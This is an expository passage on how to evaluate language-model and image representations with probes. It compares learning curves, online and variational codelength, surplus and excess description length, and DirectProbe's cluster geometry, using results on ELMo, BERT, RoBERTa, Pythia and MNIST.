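On parts of speech, the trained network's lead over the untrained one grows from 3 points with all the sentences to about 20 points with 1% of them. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that training the network contributed little. With about 400 sentences, the probe on the untrained network does worse than a lookup that ignores context, while the probe on the trained network scores less than 2 points below its result with all the sentences.

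Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with a lot of data memorises which configurations of neighbouring words go with which tag. Memorising takes many examples, because each configuration has to appear in the training sentences before the probe can learn its tag. They tested part of this explanation by training probes to identify the neighbouring words from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained networks identified neighbouring words better than probes on any of the trained ones.

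They conclude that the trained networks capture real syntactic features and that the probes do not succeed just by recovering the neighbouring words. The result does rule out the possibility that trained networks score higher because they preserve the neighbours' identities more exactly. But a trained network might still store the neighbours' grammatical categories, from which the probe could infer the tag. Even then, the network would have learned something about grammar, because its input contains only words.

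The size of the probe's training set can change which of two networks scores higher. With all the labelled sentences, a network trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input sentence, scored 91.8% on parts of speech, and the untrained network scored 93.7%. With 1% of the sentences, the autoencoder scored 80.1% and the untrained network scored 74.5%.

### What the network knew and what the probe learned

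*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) uses the learning curve to separate what a language model already represents from what training on labelled examples adds. In one task, the model must decide whether a 21-year-old is younger or older than a 35-year-old. For this task, Talmor and colleagues kept the representations fixed and trained only the small network that BERT or RoBERTa uses to fill in a missing word. Because that network is already pre-trained, the curve can start at zero examples. They trained it on between 62 and 4,000 examples and averaged the results over several random seeds.

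They summarise each curve with its highest accuracy and a weighted average that gives more weight to points with few examples. On the age task, the peak alone would have hidden a clear difference between two models. The large version of RoBERTa and one version of BERT both peaked at 100%, but RoBERTa's weighted average was 98% and BERT's was 82%. Before any training on the task, their accuracies were 98% and 70%.

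A second curve, for inputs with almost all the language removed, helps to explain this difference. The models saw only the two ages with a gap between them, and had to fill the gap with one of two nonsense words that stood for "younger" and "older". RoBERTa's accuracy fell by an average of 51 points along the curve, to chance. BERT's fell by only 15, which suggests that BERT partly learned the comparison from the labelled examples.

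In another task, the models had to choose between "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" in statements such as "a chicken ... has horns". With more training data, their accuracy rose to between 53% and 57%, but that of a baseline with non-contextual word vectors also rose, to 56%. The rise in the models' learning curves therefore had little to do with their contextual representations, and Talmor and colleagues conclude that pre-training contributed little to this task.

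A learning curve can start high because the model relies on a narrow regularity. Before any training on the task, RoBERTa compared ages almost perfectly, and it was right 76% of the time when the sentence gave years of birth instead. When the birth years were replaced with numbers typical of ages, such as 21 and 35, its accuracy fell to 12%. It seems to have compared the numbers as ages and ignored the rest of the sentence. Its high initial accuracy shows that the answer was easy to extract in the tested wording, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could compare numbers in general.

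### Online codelength

Learning curves are awkward to compare across dozens of layers and tasks. Online codelength summarises each curve as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs.

Suppose a sender has the inputs and the labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. If both have the same trained probe, the sender can transmit a label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. This is the cross-entropy loss on that example, so a better probe means a shorter message. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and sending its weights can take more bits than sending the labels directly. At 32 bits each, the 813,000 weights of an MLP take about 26 million bits, while the 950,028 part-of-speech labels in the Penn Treebank's training set take only 5.2 million bits without a probe.

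The online code avoids sending the weights:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
3. Both train a probe on the first block. They follow the same procedure on the same data, so they end up with identical probes.
4. The sender uses this probe to encode the second block.
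5. Both train a new probe on the first two blocks, the sender uses it to encode the third, and so on until the receiver has all the labels.

If the blocks end at the examples t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the online codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

where θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Nobody actually sends anything. The experimenter trains the probes, measures each one's loss on the next block and adds up the results.

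Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels in two classes, and we compare two representations, A and B. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode with either representation. The remaining 900 labels come in blocks of 100, 200 and 600.

| Labels | Examples the probe has seen | Loss and cost with A | Loss and cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1 × 100 = 100 bits | 1 × 100 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 bits | 0.9 × 100 = 90 bits |
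| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 bits | 0.7 × 200 = 140 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 × 600 = 120 bits | 0.2 × 600 = 120 bits |
| Total | | 330 bits | 450 bits |

The final loss is 0.2 bits with both representations, but the codelength is 120 bits longer for B because the probe learns more slowly from it. Researchers often divide the codelength without a probe, here 1,000 bits, by the codelength with one and call the result the compression. It is 3.0 for A and 2.2 for B.

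On a graph of loss against the number of training examples, each block is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is the loss of the probe that encodes them. The codelength is the total area of the rectangles, which approximates the area under the loss curve. It slightly overestimates that area when the curve is falling, because the probe doesn't improve within a block as a continually retrained one would.

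In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama et al. (2019) used online codelength to measure how fast language models learn a new task. They trained the models themselves, not just a probe on frozen representations. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the learning curves for BERT and ELMo approached a plateau only after about 40,000 examples.

Yogatama and colleagues then trained BERT on other labelled tasks, including other question-answering datasets, before training it on SQuAD. This raised its final F1 score on SQuAD only from 86.5 to 87.1, but reduced its codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. A major reason for the large reduction, they say, is that the extra training had also trained the model's output layer, so the first 10,000 examples no longer had to be encoded without the model's predictions. Part of the reduction therefore came from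 removing a fixed addition to the codelength. The model already scored 62.9 before it had seen any SQuAD examples.

They also mention a drawback, the "catch-up phenomenon", in which the extra code length from a bad start stays in the total. In the example above, B could match A's total only if its probe predicted all of the last 600 labels with complete certainty. To avoid this, one can switch between models and encode each block with whichever is best at that point.

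### The variational code

Voita and Titov (2020) introduced codelength to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They used both the online code and the variational code, which, unlike the online code, sends the probe's weights. Both codes approximate the minimum description length, the length of the shortest possible code for the data using only a given class of models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

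Sending every weight to full precision would be wasteful, because many of them hardly affect the predictions. The variational code therefore describes each weight by a range of acceptable values. The sender and the receiver agree beforehand on a prior α, a distribution over the weights. Training produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the others. The total cost is

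L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and it measures how far training has moved β from the prior. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over probes drawn from β. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly over an interval of length 16. If the weight must lie in a particular stretch of length 1, encoding it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If any value in a stretch of length 8 will do, it takes 1 bit, and if any value in the whole interval will do, it takes none.

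Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so the probe becomes more complex only if this reduces the bits needed for the labels by more than it increases the bits needed for the weights. Voita and Titov chose a prior that encourages training to remove whole units, so one can also inspect the size of the remaining network.

The online code has no separate term for the probe's weights, but one can calculate an implied codelength for the model. This is the online codelength minus the number of bits needed to send the labels if the receiver already had the probe trained on all the data. The difference is large if the early probes were much worse than the final one, so it reflects how slowly the probe learns.

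Voita and Titov argue on this basis that success with little data and success with a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity that links representations to labels. A small probe can express a simple rule, and a few examples are enough to find it. Zhang and Bowman had obtained clearer differences between representations by reducing the data, and Hewitt and Liang by shrinking the probe. On this view, both pairs of researchers adjusted by hand what codelength takes into account automatically.

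The argument relies on the two codes agreeing in practice, since each only approximates the minimum description length and their errors can differ. In 2018, Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes compressed labels much less well than online codes for image classifiers. Voita and Titov call the agreement in their experiments "rather surprising" and suspect that the earlier result was due to the particular variational method.

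### Real tags and random tags in ELMo

In their first experiment, Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison between part-of-speech labelling and its control task, in which every word has a random tag. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a probe known for its low selectivity. For the online code, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the training data. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's non-contextual word vectors. Codelengths are in kilobits, and lower is better.

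| Layer | Accuracy (%): real / control | Online code: real / control | Variational code: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, yet the random tags take 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. The probe is more accurate on random tags because, with enough data, it can memorise nearly all of them from these vectors, whereas a real tag may depend on the sentence. The real tags take fewer bits because words with similar vectors often share one, so the probe can apply what it learns about one word to others. It has to learn each word's random tag separately, which takes more data.

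Voita and Titov overstate the case when they write that at this layer codelength is correct and accuracy is not. The accuracies correctly describe what the probe can do with all the data. The codelengths also reflect how hard it was to reach that performance, which matters more to someone who wants to know whether the representation is organised by part of speech. Voita and Titov also state that codelengths for the control tasks are at least twice as long as for the real task. The ratio is well above two at layers 1 and 2, but only about 1.7 at layer 0.

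The sizes of the pruned probes fit this interpretation. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the accuracies at layers 1 and 2 were 97.48% and 97.31%, and with another they were 97.38% and 97.48%, so which layer appeared better depended on the seed. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart for all five seeds. Voita and Titov also tried ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task for eight of the ten, while codelength was shorter on the real task for all ten.

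Across the ten probes, the online codelength at layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits for real tags but ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits for random tags. Smaller probes needed more bits for random tags, presumably because they had less capacity to memorise them. Conclusions that depend on the exact size of the gap between the real and control tasks therefore still depend on the probe.

Codelength removes the noise from a comparison between two layers, but differences in how easily words can be recognised can still confound it. Part-of-speech tags have a shorter codelength at layer 1 than at layer 2 (96 against 115 kilobits). But random tags also have a much shorter codelength at layer 1, so its advantage may again come from words being easier to recognise there. The gap between random and real tags is larger at layer 2 (602 kilobits) than at layer 1 (419), in line with Hewitt and Liang's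 selectivity scores.

For this reason, it makes sense to use codelength together with control tasks. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) does this for Chronos, a model trained on time series. The paper requires a probe to compress the labels for the real property but not the control labels.

### Trained and random ELMo

Voita and Titov then used seven edge-probing tasks to compare ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. The table gives results for layer 1, with an extra row for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at layer 2. Each cell gives the trained network's result first, then the random one's. Codelengths are in kilobits.

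| Task | Accuracy (%) | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 209 / 273 |
| Types of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 603 / 877 |
| Dependency arc labels | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 80 / 103 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 27 / 34 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 228 / 306 |
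| Relations between nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 8.0 / 9.7 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 50.3 / 54.5 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 55 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 |

In part-of-speech tagging, probe accuracy differs by only 2.1 points between the trained and random networks, but the online code is 53% longer for the random network. Voita and Titov present such results as evidence that codelength distinguishes trained from random representations where accuracy does not.

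Much of this contrast comes from comparing a difference in percentage points with a ratio. The probe's error rate is 4.3% on the random network and 2.2% on the trained one, so it is nearly twice as high on the random network. Across the seven tasks at layer 1, the probe makes 1.2 to 2.0 times as many errors on the random network as on the trained one, and the online codes are 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. So in this experiment, codelength separates the two networks about as well as the error rate does. Codelength has a clearer advantage in the comparison with control tasks, where it reverses the order at layer 0.

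The scale also affects how the random network compares with the trained one. On parts of speech, the word vectors alone need 462 kilobits, the random network 294 and the trained one 192, so the random network's saving over the word vectors is 62% of the trained network's. The corresponding compression values are 24.5, 38.5 and 58.8, so the random network achieves only 41% of the trained network's improvement. Voita and Titov use compression when they write that context helps a random network less than half as much as a trained one.

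At layer 2, the two codes disagree about coreference. The variational code is shorter for the random network than for the trained ELMo (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code is shorter for ELMo (55 against 65). The variational difference is under 5% and may be due to chance or to the prior. Still, someone who used only the variational code would have concluded that a random network represents coreference slightly better than ELMo does. The codes agree well enough to support the broad argument about regularity, but not to settle small differences.

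### Equal accuracy, different compression

Researchers have since applied online codelength to newer models, and they use it more widely than the variational code, perhaps because it needs no change to the probe. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender bias because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their setup. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports compression for features of speech sounds in models that inflect words.

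Gjinika, Arici and colleagues probed small language models from the Pythia series in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects* (2024). One task was to tell well-formed questions from malformed ones such as "What has Melissa looked like paintings and Erin revealed?" In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy was very high at every layer, averaging 97.55%, while compression ranged from 2.1 to 10 across layers. The probe could learn the distinction from any layer, but it needed far more examples for some layers than for others.

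After only 512 of the model's training steps, a probe on the last layer reached 95.25% accuracy, with a compression of 3.77. Gjinika and colleagues take the low compression as a sign that the representation did not yet fully contain the concept, but the high accuracy suggests that it held most of the information and that the probe needed many examples to find it. These compressions would probably change with more data, because codelength depends on dataset size and their dataset for this task has only 4,000 sentences.

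### Whose learning curve is it?

A learning curve depends on both the representation and the learning algorithm, so it can't show how extractable a property is from the representation alone. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for fine-tuning language models by defining the online codelength as a function of the dataset, the starting weights and the training algorithm, including the optimiser and learning rate. The codelength also depends on the order of the examples. Random ordering adds noise without changing the expected value, and the paper advises using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

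Even rescaling a representation can change the curve, just as it can change a probe's nuclear norm. If every number in the representation is divided by 10, the probe needs larger weights to make the same predictions, so a penalty on large weights makes its predictions less confident. With few examples the penalty dominates, so the loss starts higher and falls more slowly. Rescaling both representations to a common size before training would remove this difference, but the rescaling is part of the learning procedure.

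Researchers also differ in how they compute the codelength. Voita and Titov train a probe on increasingly large portions of the data, while the study of Chronos keeps updating a single probe and mixes some older examples into each new batch. The two procedures could give different codelengths for the same representation and labels.

Tuning can hide some of the labelled data a probe needs. In the experiments with control tasks, Voita and Titov stop training an ordinary probe when its loss on a separate development set of 40,117 labelled words stops improving. If the small early probes of the online code follow the same rule, the receiver needs those labels too. Encoding them without a probe would take about 215 kilobits, more than twice the whole codelength at layer 1. Both representations in a comparison benefit from these labels, so their ranking may well stay the same, but probes at the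 left end of the curve would look better than they would if they used only the stated amount of data. Yogatama and colleagues were more careful and chose the settings for each block based on what had worked best on the previous one.

Repeating the comparison with several learning algorithms shows whether the ranking holds across them. Layer 1 of ELMo had a shorter code than layer 2 for parts of speech with all ten of Voita and Titov's probes, which is good evidence that the ranking holds for MLPs trained in the usual way. But all ten had at least one hidden layer, so the result might not carry over to linear probes. The curve's dependence on the learning algorithm isn't a problem for an engineer who has already chosen a probe and a training procedure, because the curve describes the combination that the engineer will use.

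## Which representation is better when their learning curves cross?

A probe may do better on one representation when trained on few labelled examples and on another when trained on many. The learning curves then cross, so which representation looks better depends on how much data the experimenter happens to have.

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show how the usual measures relate to the learning curve. Let L(n) be the held-out loss of a probe trained on n examples, averaged over random training sets. A score at one dataset size corresponds to the height of the curve at that n. Mutual information corresponds to the limit of L(n) as n grows, provided the probe is expressive enough. Online codelength is the area under the curve up to n.

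A probe's score at a single dataset size and its codelength both depend on the dataset size n, so either measure can change its ranking of two representations as the dataset grows. Mutual information gives the same ranking at every n, but it doesn't measure how much data the probe needs.

### A parity example

Whitney and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial task. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label is the parity of a fixed but unknown subset of them (1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones, 0 otherwise). One representation is the string itself, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time.

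With the noisy copy, a probe can output the copied label, which gives 90% accuracy at any training size. If it gives that label a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.47 bits.

With the raw bits, a probe can treat each training example as an equation about which bits belong to the subset, and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. It needs 100 independent equations to find the whole subset. With fewer, it can predict the label of a new string only if that string is a combination of training strings. After 90 independent examples, about one new string in 1,000 is such a combination, so accuracy is about 50%. After 99, half of them are, and accuracy is 75%. Some random strings add no new equation, but with 110 examples the chance of having fewer than 100 independent equations is below 1 in 1,000.

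The ranking by accuracy therefore reverses at about 100 examples, and the ranking by codelength reverses later. With the raw bits, each independent equation adds 1 bit to the codelength and all other labels add nothing, so the total stops growing at 100 bits. With the noisy copy, every label adds 0.47 bits, so the total passes 100 bits only after about 213 labels. At 150 labels, the raw bits are better by accuracy, which is almost perfect, but the noisy copy is better by codelength, with 70 bits compared to 100.

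Whether the curves cross also depends on the learning algorithm. If the subset contains at least two bits, the task is a larger version of the two-sign problem, and a linear probe never gets its loss below 1 bit on new strings. With only linear probes, the noisy copy is better at every dataset size.

### Choosing a target loss

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the loss instead of the amount of data. The experimenter chooses a target loss ε and measures what it costs to reach it. The simpler of their two measures, target-loss sample complexity, is the smallest sufficient number of examples:

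N(ε) = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

Surplus description length is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the target:

SDL(ε) = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The previous section compared two representations, A and B, in a task with 1,000 labels. The loss with A was 1 bit at first, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits after 100, 200 and 400 examples. The loss with B at the same points was 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 bits. If the target is 0.4 bits, A reaches it after 200 examples, with a surplus of 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 70 bits. B reaches it after 400 examples, with a surplus of 0.6 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 170 bits.

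Suppose another 9,000 labels arrive and the loss stays at 0.2 bits per label. A's codelength rises from 330 to 2,130 bits and B's from 450 to 2,250, so B's goes from 36% longer than A's to 6% longer. The surpluses are still 70 and 170 bits.

Whitney and colleagues first define the surplus relative to the entropy of the label given the input, which is the lowest loss any predictor can reach. This version can be infinite, although they write that it is bounded. If the gap between the loss and the entropy shrinks like c/n after n examples, as is typical for a probe with a fixed number of weights, the sum of the gaps grows without limit, like log n. A target slightly above the entropy avoids this problem, because a probe whose loss approaches the entropy will reach the target after finitely many examples. It also removes the need to know the exact entropy, which can rarely be known.

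To estimate the surplus, they measure the loss at 10 to 20 dataset sizes and add up the areas of rectangles, as for the online code. For the sample complexity, they find the interval in which the loss reaches the target and subdivide it. If the probe still misses the target with all the data, both measures give only a lower bound. The sample complexity is then larger than the dataset size, and the surplus is at least the area measured so far.

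### Handwritten digits

Their first experiment uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, to compare raw pixels with two learned representations. One comes from a small image network trained on photographs from CIFAR-10, and the other from an autoencoder that compresses each digit to eight numbers. They rescaled each representation to a common mean and variance, so differences of scale can't explain the results. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers, and the target was 0.1 nats. The table gives the loss, codelength and surplus in nats.

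| Training examples | Measure | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Codelength | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | Surplus | > 117 | > 141 | > 88 |
| 60 | Sample complexity | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| 31,936 | Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Codelength | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | Surplus | 261 | 1,837 | > 1,705 |
| 31,936 | Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | > 31,936 |

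Loss and codelength both rank the autoencoder higher with 60 examples and the photograph network higher with 31,936. The new measures can't rank the two representations at 60 examples, because no probe has come close to the target.

At the larger size, the photograph network needs roughly a ninth as many examples as the raw pixels. The ratio is approximate because Whitney and colleagues report the first training-set size they tried at which the loss was below the target. Neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of about 1.6, so the photograph network's true requirement could be between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples.

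Of the other two representations, raw pixels have the lower sample complexity, since they reached the target and the autoencoder did not. The surplus leaves their order uncertain, because the autoencoder's lower bound of 1,705 is below the pixels' 1,837, so its true surplus could be smaller. If the autoencoder's loss stayed at 0.13, its surplus would exceed the pixels' after about 4,400 more examples.

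### Parts of speech in ELMo

The second experiment repeats Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task on the three layers of ELMo, again with a target of 0.1 nats.

| Labelled words | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Surplus | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| 474,838 | Loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
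| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Sample complexity | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0, the non-contextual word vectors, has the shortest codelength at 461 words, and layer 1 has the shortest at 474,838. Layer 1 has the lowest validation loss at both sizes, though layers 0 and 2 change places. Layer 1's lead of 0.01 at the smaller size is practically a tie, since each point on the curve averages only four runs. Whitney and colleagues write that the representation with the lowest validation loss also differs between the two sizes, which is true of the digits but not here.

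The surpluses and codelengths in this table can't come from the same estimate of the curve. Codelength can exceed surplus by at most the target loss summed over all labels, which is 47,484 nats for the larger dataset, but for layer 2 the difference is 58,399. Whitney and colleagues tried extra dataset sizes near the target, which may explain part of the discrepancy. If the codelengths are right, the surpluses must be at least 44,920, 5,165 and 17,985 nats for layers 0, 1 and 2. The order of the layers stays the same, but the surpluses for layers 1 and 2 would be much larger than the published ones.

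### Does a target loss solve the problem?

Which representation is best can depend on the choice of target, just as it can depend on the dataset size. With a target of 0.7 nats, the autoencoder is the best representation of the digits, because it reaches the target with 60 examples and the other two do not. With a target of 0.1 nats, it is the worst by sample complexity. In the parity example, the noisy copy is better for a target of 0.5 bits, which it reaches at once, but the raw bits are better for a target of 0.1 bits, which the noisy copy never reaches.

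Whitney and colleagues can reply that a target loss is easier to justify than a dataset size. An engineer may know that labels are expensive and that a detector needs 80% accuracy, which can replace loss as the target in sample complexity, whereas the size of the available dataset is often arbitrary. This is a good reply when the application sets the target, but a researcher who wants to know whether layer 1 encodes grammar better than layer 2 has no such target.

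For research, Whitney and colleagues recommend benchmarks with a fixed task, probe and target. The target is based on the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs. In a blog post about their paper, they add a small margin for estimation error (Whitney et al., 2020). This keeps the target above the entropy, but a small probe may still be unable to reach a target set by a large model. It seems safer to report the measures for several targets, or to show the whole curve and say where it crosses others.

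Both estimates also assume that the loss never rises as the probe gets more data. Otherwise, the first size that meets the target may do so only by chance. To guard against noise, the algorithm in the paper's appendix accepts an estimate as complete only if the measured loss is at most half the target. The published tables use the target itself as the cut-off, and the ELMo losses of 0.08 and 0.09 would fail the stricter test. The proof allows for very noisy measurements, with one test example per training set, so the looser cut-off may be reasonable. Still, layer 2's sample complexity depends on a loss only 0.01 nats below the target.

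The choice of learning algorithm still matters just as much. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining several algorithms, for example by switching between them as the data grows. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) develops a codelength based on switching among several probes instead of relying on one of limited capacity. In the parity example, a code that could switch between a linear probe and Gaussian elimination would show that the raw bits determine the label, but a researcher would first have to include elimination among the options.

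### Excess description length

In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no target and works for any finite dataset. They developed it for fine-tuning, but the definition also applies to a probe. Excess description length is the implied codelength for the model from the previous section, computed with the final model's loss on held-out examples, L_test, instead of its loss on the training labels:

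EDL = L_online − n × L_test

In the example with A and B, if the final loss is 0.2 bits, the excess is 330 − 200 = 130 bits for A and 450 − 200 = 250 bits for B. This excess measures how much the model learned from the labels that helps it predict new ones.

Donoway and colleagues compare this excess with a finite version of surplus description length, which subtracts n × L\*, where L\* is the lowest loss any model of the same kind can reach. The final model's expected loss can't be lower than L\*, so the excess is at most the surplus, apart from sampling error in the test loss. They prove that the expected excess is never negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Overfitting can violate this condition and make the excess negative.

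They also write that the excess converges to the surplus as the dataset grows, but their proof shows only that the difference *per example* goes to zero. If the final loss approaches L\* like 1/√n, the total difference grows like √n.

If the labels are drawn at random for each example, the expected excess is zero, because the training labels do not help to predict the test labels. This does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where a probe can use memorised tags on new sentences and the excess can be large.

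A low excess therefore doesn't show that a representation is good, since the probe may have had little left to learn or may have learned nothing. In the parity example, the noisy copy has an excess of zero at every size. The raw bits have an excess of almost zero at 50 examples, since each label has taken about 1 bit to encode and the final probe would still need about 1 bit per label. At 200 examples their excess is 100 bits, because the probe has learned the rule. Someone who chose the representation with the lower excess would pick the noisy copy, although the raw bits now allow perfect predictions. Surplus description length avoids this mistake when the target is low, because the surplus keeps growing for a representation that never reaches the target.

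The excess also changes with the size of the dataset. Donoway and colleagues show this with a task made up of K separate facts, where each example teaches one fact at random and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. The expected excess is approximately

EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

For 100 facts worth 1 bit each, the total excess is 9 bits after 50 examples and about 53 bits after 179, and it approaches 100 bits as the number of examples grows. The excess per example rises until there are about 1.79 examples per fact (179 examples here) and then falls.

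Donoway and colleagues use this shape to distinguish teaching a model something new from eliciting an ability it already has. The excess per example should rise at first during teaching, as the model acquires the parts of the skill, but fall from the start during elicitation, because the model needs only a few examples to identify which ability to use. They warn that learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve, and recommend scoring only the answer itself.

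*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to language models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably well. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to achieve a large fraction of a model's best performance. These experiments change the model's own weights, so they do not show that the same pattern distinguishes what a frozen representation encodes from what a probe learns.

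### Judging a representation by its geometry

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, try to avoid choosing a classifier. They observed that the accuracy of the same classifier on the same representation could vary by almost 8 points between training runs, and that different representations do best with different classifiers. They therefore study the set of all classifiers that fit the training data, which they call the version space. Nobody can list that set, so DirectProbe approximates it from the regions that the labels occupy:

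1. Treat every training example as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label.
3. Merge them, unless the region spanned by the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label.
4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

If the procedure ends with one cluster per label, a linear boundary can separate any two labels in the training data. More clusters than labels suggest that the boundaries are not linear. On a part-of-speech task with 17 tags, BERT, ELMo and the smaller RoBERTa each gave 17 clusters, while the larger RoBERTa gave 1,487.

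This count is very sensitive to a few examples. A linear classifier fitted 99.97% of the 16,860 training words on the larger RoBERTa, so it misclassified only about five. The count is also a poor guide to accuracy on new words. The best classifier on the larger RoBERTa scored 94.3%, while the best on the larger BERT scored 89.5%, even though BERT had 17 neat clusters.

One cluster per label may not mean much in a small dataset either. In 768 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate 769 points in general position into any two groups. One of Zhou and Srikumar's tasks, classifying the meanings of prepositions, has 4,282 training examples for 46 labels, or 93 per label on average. Two labels together average about 186 examples, so most pairs would probably be linearly separable even if the labels were shuffled.

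Zhou and Srikumar get more information from the distances between clusters. For this preposition task, fine-tuning BERT increased the smallest distance between clusters with different labels from 0.78 to 4.23, and the best accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.6%. But like the nuclear norm, these distances depend on the scale of the vectors. Zhou and Srikumar don't describe any rescaling, so some of the increase may reflect longer vectors.

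Their most useful result for comparing representations comes from assigning each test example to its nearest cluster. On part-of-speech labelling with the smaller BERT, this was 93.6% accurate, close to the 94.1% of the best of 21 classifiers. On relations between nouns, it was 80.3% accurate, against 86.4% for the best classifier. The nearest-cluster rule avoids the variation that comes from training with random starting weights. It is still a classifier, though, and it assumes that distance in the representation reflects similarity of label.

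That assumption fails for parity. With 110 random strings of 100 bits, a linear boundary can almost certainly separate the two labels, so DirectProbe would find two clusters, which suggests that the task is linear and easy. On new strings, the nearest-cluster rule would score about 50%, while Gaussian elimination would almost always score 100%. The version space contains the correct rule and a vast number of wrong ones, and we cannot tell from its geometry which of them a learning algorithm will find.

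Zhou and Srikumar deliberately leave sample complexity aside and compute their clusters from one training set of fixed size. Testing whether the ranking of two representations changes with more data would require repeating the clustering on larger and larger subsets and plotting the nearest-cluster accuracy, which would produce another learning curve.

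## How many labelled examples does a probe need?

The number depends on what the experimenter wants to establish. A few dozen examples may show that a property is predictable, while ranking two similar representations can take thousands. The training examples determine how well the probe performs, and the test examples determine how precisely the experimenter can measure that performance.

### Why training accuracy shows nothing

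A linear boundary in d dimensions can separate d + 1 points in general position into any two groups. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can therefore fit 4,097 such examples perfectly, whatever their labels. With only 1,000 examples, 100% training accuracy is guaranteed to be achievable, even if the labels are random. Even with 8,194 examples, twice the limit, a separating boundary exists for half of all possible labellings.

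Jalal-Kamali's probe had far more inputs than he had prompts, so he split the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. He chose the penalty on large weights by a second cross-validation within the training parts, so the scored prompts never influenced the choice.

Random labels can test whether such a procedure works. *To See or To Please* (2026) trains probes on models that process images and text, and the probes distinguish inputs with and without the real image almost perfectly. The paper then trains the same kind of probe on three of the models, using random labels for 1,000 inputs. Average held-out accuracy was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer exceeded 53%. Unlike the random tags in a control task, these labels follow no pattern that carries over to held-out inputs, so a score well above chance would point to a fault such as a leak between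 training and test data.

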